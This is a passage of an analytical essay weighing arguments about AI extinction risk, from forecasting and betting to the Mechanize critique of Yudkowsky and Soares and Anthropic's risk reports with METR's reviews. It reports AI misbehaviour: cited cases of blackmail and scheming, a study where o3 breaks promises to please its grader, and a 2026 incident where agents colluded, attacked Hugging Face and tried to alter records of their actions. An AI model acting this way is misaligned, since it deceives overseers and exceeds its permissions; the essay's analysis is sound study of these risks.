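The conclusion is too strong. In their calculation, the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck would affect both equally and cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, which is roughly how many questions of all kinds Jotto999 had answered by 2022. Someone could run that test, but it wouldn't establish that skill at forecasting rare events carries over to extinction, so their objection on that point stands.

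Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push people towards high estimates. Under the log score, anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens takes an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure of the risk will tend to report the higher end of her range. But suppose she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The average is 0.37%, nearly four times the middle figure. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the scoring rule rewards reporting the average. She isn't exaggerating if she does so, because the average is the probability her beliefs imply.

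### Why use the numbers anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus and so had a professional interest in forecasting, answered them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words like "negligible" hide how much people disagree. She also found it useful to watch a group's estimate change. In December 2021, 100 Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. The estimate was 45% in late January and reached 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

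The Ukraine example is only one success, and the forecasters had more evidence than anybody has about extinction. A mistake in Hickman's essay supports her case better. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, that person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards is one in 100,000, already ten times the total risk the person started with.

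Nobody could have found that mistake if Hickman had written "negligible" and "rather worried". So a probability with no method behind it still lets people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent with each other, even when they can't check whether those beliefs are accurate. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project passes this test. A 1% chance of the METR finding multiplied by a 1% risk of catastrophe after it is 0.01%, well below their initial estimate of 0.1%.

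A government that doesn't estimate the risk still makes a judgment about it, since rejecting a precaution treats the risk as too low to justify taking it. Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is to choose policies that work across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked in the comments whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

### Do low estimates pass the same test?

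The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk from AI has no better reference class or theory behind it than the AI experts' 3%, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody should take any of the forecasting tournament's numbers too seriously. A flat denial of the risk has to meet the same demand for a grounded probability. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells a television presenter not to worry about extinction by 2030, which implies a probability close to zero. The short deadline makes that easier to defend than a similar claim about 2100, but it is still a forecast about something without precedent.

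Structured models have the same problem when they give low estimates. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, after allowing for uncertainty in each step of the argument. A sceptic who welcomes this figure but rejects Carlsmith's method would be applying different standards to very similar work.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less even-handed about forecasting errors. They give several reasons why forecasters might overstate the risk, including that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons for understating it only in a footnote, where they call them less persuasive and outside the essay's scope, because the people asking for restrictions have the burden of proof. That explains why they would examine high estimates first, but it doesn't show that most errors are overestimates. They also say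 that if people trust any of the estimates, they should trust those of trained forecasters over those of AI experts. But in Todd's comparison, the AI experts predicted recent AI progress better.

The charge is strongest against a claim near the end of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and they promise to argue for this in a later essay. Hickman asks by how much. They could reply that someone can know that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as doctors knew that smoking caused cancer before they could tell a patient his exact odds. But the doctors had data on smokers. Narayanan and Kapoor have no record of superintelligent AI under strict or loose rules, so by their own standard they are also offering governments advice based on a guess. The charge holds against this claim,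 but it doesn't affect their argument that the high estimates are unreliable.

### Betting on extinction

Cowen has also argued that people who fear an AI catastrophe should short the stock market, meaning bet that prices will fall. More recently, he was asking them for predictions that people could invest in, according to Matthew Yglesias in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). In 2014, Alexander had accused Yglesias of an isolated demand for rigor over air strikes.

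Yglesias expected Cowen to dislike his answer, which was that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which he did profitably, and to take a job at Anthropic for the stock, which he didn't. Some recommended options that pay only if the whole stock market rises a lot. He explained that these people believe AI will become transformative and that this carries a real chance of human extinction. They want their policies because of the extinction risk, but the belief that AI will be transformative matters far more to an investor, so the investors who disagree with them are those who think AI is a bubble.

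Nobody can spend money after an extinction. Suppose an investor sees a 20% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years and an 80% chance that humanity survives and share prices triple. Her shares are worthless to her in the first case, but so is everything else she might have bought, including a bet against the market. Only the second case can affect her choice, so she should own shares. Shorting makes sense if she expects prices to fall while people are still alive to collect, for example because a smaller AI disaster comes first. Some people who worry about AI expect that, and Cowen's challenge is fair to them.

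Two people can bet on extinction if the worrier takes the money at the start. Suppose a sceptic pays the worrier $100 now, and she repays him in ten years if the world still exists. At 5% interest, an ordinary loan would grow to $163. If she puts the chance of extinction at 20%, she should agree to repay up to $204 (163/0.8), because she sees only an 80% chance of having to repay. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would accept anything over about $163, so both should accept $180.

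Such a bet is weak evidence of what either of them believes. Her $204 is about 7.4% interest a year, and many people who don't expect extinction borrow at higher rates. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that she won't pay him back for ordinary reasons, he needs about $181, so he would refuse the $180 bet even though their probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of 200.

Market prices are some evidence about the worriers' belief that AI will soon transform the economy, but not much evidence about whether people will survive it. The experts whose discussions informed *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gave the markets' apparent lack of reaction as one reason to doubt that transformative AI was close. They also mentioned interest rates, presumably because people who expected to be very rich or dead within a few years would save less, and borrowers would have to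 pay more. Rates and share prices can therefore count against the worriers' forecast, and a profit on Nvidia can count in its favour. Yglesias found it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism about AI, but he also blamed the optimists for calling them doomers and then wondering why they don't invest as if the world were doomed.

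## Demands that warnings make testable predictions

Cowen wanted people who warn about AI to produce a model, while Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu want them to make predictions that could be proven wrong before any catastrophe. The three founded Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work, and their critics tell them that doing so will destroy the world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, which the three consider the nearest thing those critics have to a standard text.

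A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would conflict with it. "This kettle will boil within five minutes" is falsifiable, unlike "this kettle will boil when it's ready". The book's title is falsifiable too, since people could build a superintelligence and survive, but that experiment can't help anyone decide whether to build one. So Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory behind the title predicts about earlier, weaker systems. If it predicts nothing about them, they consider it "functionally unfalsifiable".

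They ask for a theory with evidence behind it. That demand is much easier to meet than a demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence, which they say would be unreasonable.

### Aliens, ice cream and Mink

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers don't get to choose what an AI ends up wanting. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a neural network so that its outputs score better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, and say that nobody watching our ancestors evolve could easily have predicted that people would love ice cream. They think an AI's preferences will be just as hard to predict and will almost certainly differ from ours, and that a powerful enough AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own.

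Barnett and colleagues complain that the book argues for this mostly through parables. The chapter with the main argument contains about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about Galvanic, a fictional company that trains an AI named Mink. They found effectively no empirical research in it. One of the book's three parts is a story about another fictional AI, Sable. A parable can't show that an argument's premises are true of real systems, though it can make the argument easier to follow.

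They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent can change every connection in the network. They think training is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* answered that developers reach all those connections only through a simple scoring rule, which would easily fit into DNA, and that they mostly choose the rule by intuition and trial and error. This is a good reply, because being able to change every connection is little help to a developer who doesn't know which changes would make the system honest. The upbringing comparison also assumes that the learner has a human brain. Still, we can't learn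 much from either comparison about what an AI will want, which is a reason to look at actual AI systems.

### Six cases of bad behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do discuss actual systems in an online appendix. They list six cases:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailing, scheming and writing computer worms
- several models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic invented
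- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks
- Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT flattering its users excessively after an update
- chatbots driving users to delusion, psychosis and suicide

They write that these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts, and nothing like what one would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that the cases therefore support a theory of "human drives" instead.

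The cases count against the theory that making AIs nice is easy. They are much less helpful for judging whether AIs have alien or human drives, because language models learn from human writing and would probably imitate human faults whatever their underlying drives. Nobody in the dispute had said in advance what an alien fault would look like. One forum commenter thought that driving people to suicide was at least somewhat alien, since many people would find it morally incomprehensible, although people have also driven each other to suicide.

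Another commenter, Tristan, called the question of alien preferences a red herring because an AI needn't be very strange to be a threat. A superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. Yarrow, who defended the Mechanize essay, replied that this was a different argument from the one in the book. That is true, so Barnett and colleagues could be right about the six cases without having shown that AI is safe. Their one argument on this point is that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should presumably accept morally similar AIs. But the six cases are all examples of human faults, and an AI with those faults may still lack human restraint.

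### What friendly behaviour proves

Barnett and colleagues observe that the millions of people who use AI every day rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think this shows little, because developers trained the models repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could cast suspicion on anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

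The cookies are a poor comparison because we know a great deal about why people bring cookies to work, and nobody has spent months rewarding this colleague for seeming generous. A job applicant's good manners at an interview would be a closer one. We'd expect them from a pleasant person and from an unpleasant one who wants the job, so they are weak evidence of which has applied. Barnett and colleagues are right, though, that the possibility of a hidden motive is not evidence that one exists.

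Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat good behaviour as worthless if they count bad behaviour in their favour. Yudkowsky gave the reason himself in *Demands for Particular Proof*, a set of appendices to an earlier essay. If seeing some evidence *E* would make a hypothesis *H* more probable, then failing to see it must make *H* less probable:

if P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*), then P(*H* | not *E*) < P(*H*)

The two changes in confidence needn't be the same size. Suppose that cases like the six had a 95% chance of turning up if the alien-drives theory is true, and a 70% chance if it is false. Someone who gave the theory a 50% chance should raise that to 58% after seeing them, and should have lowered it to 14% if none had ever turned up. On these invented numbers, the six cases support the theory weakly, and their absence would have been much stronger evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply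 that some such cases were always likely to turn up, whether or not the theory is true, but then the six cases are little evidence for it.

### Logical rudeness

A commenter named David thought that Yudkowsky had answered the Mechanize essay years earlier. David said that Barnett and colleagues, by insisting on empirical evidence, were committing what Yudkowsky calls logical rudeness, and he linked to LessWrong's short wiki entry *Logical Rudeness*. The philosopher Peter Suber invented the term for replies that protect a person from having to deal with a criticism. Yudkowsky uses it more broadly, and one of his examples is a creationist who ignores all the fossils biologists have dug up and will accept only a videotape of apes evolving into humans.

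*Demands for Particular Proof* explains what is wrong with asking for a videotape of apes turning into humans as proof of evolution. If a camera could see into the past and showed no such change, that would be strong evidence against evolution. But we have no camera like that, so we would lack the tape whether or not evolution happened, and its absence is not evidence either way. Yudkowsky says people make a similar mistake when they want to see a complete artificial general intelligence before they will accept that anyone should work on making one safe.

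Barnett and colleagues explicitly decline to make that demand. They ask about systems that already exist, and the videotape argument defends the book only if the book's theory implies that today's systems would look the same whether the theory is true or false. Another commenter argued for something close to this, writing that some dangers might not appear, or might be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, the commenter argued, that is reason enough to worry that a superhuman AI might do it, even if current models can't. The commenter added that when researchers do produce the behaviour in a test, people dismiss the test as a toy.

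Logical arguments count as evidence here, because a sound argument should change what people believe about its conclusion. But the argument about deception shows only that something could happen, while the book's title says that it will, and to everyone. Closing that gap takes premises about how training usually turns out, which are claims about the world and need some kind of support. The complaint about toys is fair against critics who ask for a demonstration and then reject every one as artificial. It doesn't fit Barnett and colleagues very well, since they mostly object that the six cases are human and rare. They do set aside the strange behaviour of models under "jailbreaking" prompts, which users write to get around a model's restrictions, because they think a superintelligence wouldn't face inputs chosen to trip it up.

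Yudkowsky's original essay, *Logical Rudeness*, gives Barnett and colleagues some support. In it he says it is rude to weaken a claim under pressure without admitting it, or to keep swapping one argument for another, and they accuse him of much the same thing. They say that he and Soares failed to predict language models, failed to predict that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with all of it. But they don't quote the earlier predictions that the later ones supposedly contradict, so a reader of their essay can't check whether he shifted. According to the wiki entry, Suber himself warned that a rude arguer may still be right, and that it is rude to avoid a criticism by complaining about the critic's manners.

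Much of the forum discussion was about money. One commenter distrusted the Mechanize founders because they profit from faster AI. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and asked why only one side was being accused. Yudkowsky explained that he had also received a separate gift of cryptocurrency, which he understood was partly meant to leave him free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice, in 2001 when he realised that somebody might need to work on alignment, and in the early 2020s when he decided that the technical work wouldn't be finished in time. These examples show that his views change, but neither identifies something that a current AI system could do, or fail to do, that would make him less worried.

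### Could the assurance fail a test?

Barnett and colleagues have their own theory of how AI will be made safe. They expect companies to do it the way they did with cars and planes, by releasing products, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this can't work for AI, because engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to resist them, and the ideas must then work the first time on a system that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line between the two kinds of system. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar stage, when they can resist control in some situations but not in others. During that stage, they write, "we will be able to observe problems, iterate, and course-correct".

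The assurance that developers can correct faults through iteration is hard to test. If developers fix a model's misbehavior, iteration has worked, and if they haven't fixed it yet, it counts as work still to be done. For a system that can't resist correction, a series of failed repairs could gradually undermine the assurance. For a system that can resist, the clearest refutation would be a fault that it concealed until nobody could do anything about it. That evidence would come too late to be useful, as would proof that the book's title was right. Barnett and colleagues name no earlier observation that would make them give up the assurance.

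Skeptics of the warnings could have named some testable predictions of their own. If they are right, serious faults should show up in small incidents before they cause large ones, and developers should be able to spot them without relying on luck. Fixes should also carry over to situations that the developers didn't train on, including those that appear unmonitored to the system.

Their main evidence is that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found problems and fixed them. This record is better evidence than a story about Mink, and it supports the claim that iteration works when developers can see the fault and the model can't interfere with the repair. But none of those models could have seriously interfered, so applying the record to systems that can means extrapolating from weak systems to strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares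 also extrapolate this way, but they reach the opposite conclusion.

Barnett and colleagues also imagine parents using genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer. The descendants could eventually overpower everyone else, but society would have many chances to notice problems along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine dragons, and argue that it makes little difference whether they grow up quickly or slowly, because once grown they will all roast you. Barnett and colleagues dismiss this example because dragons don't exist, but the engineered superhumans don't exist either. Both examples can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but neither is evidence about AI.

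So the charge of an isolated demand holds against their assurance about systems that can resist correction, but not against their criticism of the book, which claims far more than they do. They write at one point that we should "presumably" be able to make AI safer by iteration. If they had kept that word throughout, they would have needed much less evidence, but they would also have offered less reassurance.

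### Pleasing the grader

Barnett and colleagues thought the most plausible risks from AI were ones already visible in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by means its makers didn't intend. Researchers have since learned a good deal more about reward hacking.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training, will reward. The two motives usually produce identical behaviour, because graders usually reward what developers want. To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a single training run and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing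 the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and faced a coding task that tempted it to break the promise.

| | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
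| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. The same happened in a second test, where models could falsify reports, and with trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use in code. Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders, while their choices between users and leaders changed comparatively little. This contrast makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

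All of this comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The models had also had no safety training, the stage at which a developer would try to correct such a habit, so we can't tell from the experiment whether iteration would have fixed it. Højmark and colleagues suspect that safety training may instead teach a model what its graders want to see. They present this as a hypothesis, but they give a few hand-picked examples of models that recognised a direct test of this kind and chose the user's preference because they expected the test to reward it. This behaviour should worry developers who rely on noticing problems.

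Yudkowsky and Soares could cite the result as a case of an AI learning something its makers did not intend. But they also said that an AI's preferences would be practically impossible to predict, and the researchers had predicted the direction of this change, because pleasing the grader earns a good score on almost any task. Barnett and colleagues had written that "you do get what you train for". In a way this was true for OpenAI, which trained the model to satisfy a grader, but the result would not reassure anyone who hoped it was training the model to be honest.

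### The agents and the message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could break into software. It had meant to isolate the agents from each other, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. Some risked their own scores to get information for the group, and many looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. METR also describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

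The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that they expected reward hacking and a period in which AI systems could resist control in some circumstances. The agents weren't trying to kill anyone, and people found out what they had done. The tampering fits the essay less well, because iteration depends on developers being able to see what went wrong, and these agents were working on ways to falsify the record, with some small successes.

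Yudkowsky and Soares can say that capable systems pursued a goal nobody had intended to give them and treated the safeguards as obstacles. They can't claim much credit for foreseeing reward hacking. A forum commenter traced it to a 1998 paper in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards a target and not penalised for riding away, went round in circles. Wanting a passing score and being willing to cheat for it also don't look very alien. But the scale of the attack surprised even someone whose job is to study such behaviour. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot.

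The incident makes it possible to test the assurance in a way that wasn't possible in 2025, because these agents could interfere slightly with people's ability to correct them. METR didn't assess OpenAI's planned repairs. If later and more capable agents stop conspiring against their scorers, even when they believe nobody is reading their messages, Barnett and colleagues will have better evidence than the history of GPT-1 to GPT-5. If the agents only become harder to catch, that should count against the assurance, but people would still have to catch some of them to know it had happened.

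## Demands that developers and sceptics prove AI safe

The Mechanize founders are confident that developers can repair AI as they go, but many people want such assurances proved before companies build anything more powerful. Sceptics can then make the charge of isolated demands for rigor themselves, because the people who ask for proof that AI is safe also take medicines and cross bridges that nobody ever proved safe.

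### No technology was ever proved safe

Proving a technology safe would mean showing that it will never cause serious harm, and nobody can do that even for a kitchen knife. Engineers accept evidence that a risk is tolerable, and they collect most of it after people have started using the technology. So a demand for proof amounts to a ban, and the person making it hasn't asked to ban anything else. She usually has no proof that her own policy is safe either. If AI development paused, people whom AI would have helped to cure might die, or a less careful country might take the lead.

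Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related complaint in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They wrote that people sometimes judge safety research by whether it can guarantee that a future superintelligence will share human values, a goal they called "fuzzy and unrealistic". By that measure the research has failed, although it has produced many ways to make accidents less likely.

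The usual answer is that other technologies became safe because people survived their failures and learned from them, which nobody could do after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators stopped them, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Workers and customers died in those industries, but other people were left to learn from the failures.

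A common statistical rule is that if something has worked *n* times without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. An airline can fly that often, and if a plane crashes, investigators can find out why. AI developers can run a model millions of times, but those trials help only if the next model, and the situations it is used in, are like the ones they tested.

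People have also asked for evidence of safety in advance when other technologies seemed capable of irreversible harm. Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, physicists examined whether its collisions could destroy the Earth. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years and the Earth was still here. AI developers have no such record to point to.

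The charge succeeds against someone who demands literal proof from AI developers and nobody else, but not against someone who demands strong evidence wherever a failure would be permanent. She still has to show that the failure is likely enough to justify precaution, because people can imagine almost any invention ending the world.

### The careful hospital and the careless website

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, and they think people can control it with mostly existing methods, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system access only to what it needs. They call this the median outcome and put no probability on it, so their claim is much weaker than a claim that AI is safe. But they also use it to argue against drastic measures aimed at superintelligence, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to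 be a normal technology.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from areas where mistakes have serious consequences. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One newer tool, made by the company Epic, predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners rearranged their buildings to suit it.

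The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Scott Alexander works with, expects AI to advance much faster. It replied that the two were "only looking at the most conservative actors", while the boldest ones would set the pace. Its example was Elon Musk's site X, which had released an untested update that led to Grok's MechaHitler remarks. X briefly took the chatbot down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The group also argued that hospitals adopt sepsis software through committees and training sessions, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT.

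| Evidence | Cited by |
|---|---|
| 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| That use came to 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions | AI Futures Project |
| Use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year | AI Futures Project |
| 51% of surveyed government employees used AI at least several times a week | AI Futures Project |

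These figures are compatible. A doctor who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts as a user but adds almost nothing to the hours of AI use at work, which average between 12 and 84 minutes of a 40-hour week across everybody. The AI Futures Project is right that time is a poor measure of importance. It gives the example of the American tariffs of 2025, which a White House official might have got from a chatbot in one session, though the government denies it. But the share of people who use AI is a poor measure too, because a lawyer who tidies up an email with it counts the same as one who lets it write her brief. Neither side had figures for how often people let AI make an important decision without checking it, which would be a better guide to the risk of accidents.

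The two sides also considered different users of AI. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, so the forecast might still be right even if hospitals took decades to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis. Their best evidence for slow adoption therefore comes from institutions that matter little to the AI Futures Project's forecast.

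The AI Futures Project's evidence is thinnest on its most important claim, that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and soon far surpass people. It refers readers to its own forecasts and argues that human ability isn't a natural ceiling, because every generation of geniuses and athletes is overtaken by a better one. A commenter who agreed with its overall case replied that such improvements tend to shrink, and that Einstein wasn't exponentially smarter than Newton. In a footnote, the group mentions a study in which AI made programmers slower, and says this only adds to its argument, since people will adopt AI even faster once it works. That is a reasonable point about adoption, but the group also expects AI to speed up research inside AI companies, and a tool that slows programmers down is evidence against that.

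After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reconsidered their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. In doing so, they largely conceded the AI Futures Project's point about careless actors, since the careless actor in this case was a leading AI company.

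They maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. If so, the methods were good enough but OpenAI didn't use them, so their assurance depends on how companies behave as well as on what engineers know. They also say that events supported their expectation of gradual change, because the rogue agents became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. The incidents fit that expectation, but agents that were good at hiding their tracks might not have become known.

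### Extinction and social trust

The AI Futures Project also accused Narayanan and Kapoor of applying their standard of evidence selectively. *AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk it discusses. Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" to mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. They also repeat their complaint that probabilities of AI catastrophe are not based on similar past events or a precise model.

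The AI Futures Project replied that nobody has an objective probability of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group's better comparison was with Narayanan and Kapoor's own warning in the essay that AI may erode social trust and weaken democracy. The group pointed out that nobody has a precise model of those dangers, and thought nobody should have to produce one before worrying about them.

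Narayanan and Kapoor clearly ask for a grounded probability in one case and not in the other. How alike the cases are depends on the harm. Discrimination by AI isn't much like extinction, because researchers have found it in existing systems. The erosion of social trust is a closer comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite social media as a precedent, but they themselves describe the research on its harms as inconclusive and contested.

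They could also answer that they demand a grounded probability only when a government wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a good defence of worrying about social trust, but a weaker one if they want governments to act on that worry. The AI Futures Project asked whether rules against AI bias would also limit freedom on the basis of contested beliefs. The charge therefore holds if they would support coercive rules to protect social trust on the present evidence. If they dropped the double standard, they would have to count extinction among the dangers worth worrying about.

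The AI Futures Project's favourite comparison is COVID-19. In March 2020 Tyler Cowen described two camps, "growthers" who extrapolated from the spread in Wuhan and "base-raters" who thought the worst outcomes unlikely even if they couldn't say exactly why. The growthers were right, and Cowen leaned towards them. The group considered whether it was unfair to choose this example over the comet scare of 1910, and answered that it only wanted people to stop treating great uncertainty as safety. One pandemic can't show how often growthers are right, but that principle doesn't depend on this example.

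### Agreeing with Anthropic and rejecting its proof

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about AI in general, but Anthropic has made an assurance about particular models, and outsiders have examined its argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low" as of mid-July. The year before, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was slightly more reassuring, calling the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

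The 2026 argument has eight main claims. According to Anthropic, its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, and the misalignment it knows about should do little damage. Anthropic thinks it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. It expects its safeguards to catch most of what remains.

Anthropic gives four reasons for calling hidden misalignment "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. It thinks two of these show only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a flaw. If someone starts at 50% and each reason divides the odds of hidden misalignment by three, four independent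 reasons reduce the odds by a factor of 81 and the probability to 1.2%. If all four are the same piece of evidence counted four times, the probability drops only to 25%. One possible shared flaw, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can make both the present tests and the past record look better than they should.

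In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

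Accepting the conclusion and rejecting the proof can look inconsistent, but the two judgements concern different parts of the risk. In simplified form:

risk = P(able to cause a catastrophe) × P(misaligned, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

If a model has only a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk can't exceed 1%, even if the model is certainly misaligned and every safeguard fails. A reviewer can therefore agree that the risk is low while thinking the evidence about alignment is poor. That reason for agreeing disappears as models improve. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 1% chance of misalignment and a 5% chance that the safeguards fail give a risk of 0.025%. If those last two chances are 20% and 50%, the risk is 5%, which is 200 times as high. All these numbers are invented, but they show why METR's agreement about the July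 models gives little reassurance about their successors.

The charge would fail if Anthropic brought it against METR. METR's own best guess also rests on incomplete evidence, but a best guess needs less support than a confident denial. METR has also been fairly consistent. It agreed with the conclusion of the 2025 pilot report. In its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) objected to the strength of some of Anthropic's reasoning and doubted that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Two months later, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating research and development, didn't adequately support its conclusion.

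The October review was fairly brief. Its three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

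Giving reviewers more access didn't let the public see more of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, and someone worried about AI might share it, but the removal leaves readers relying on METR's word. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

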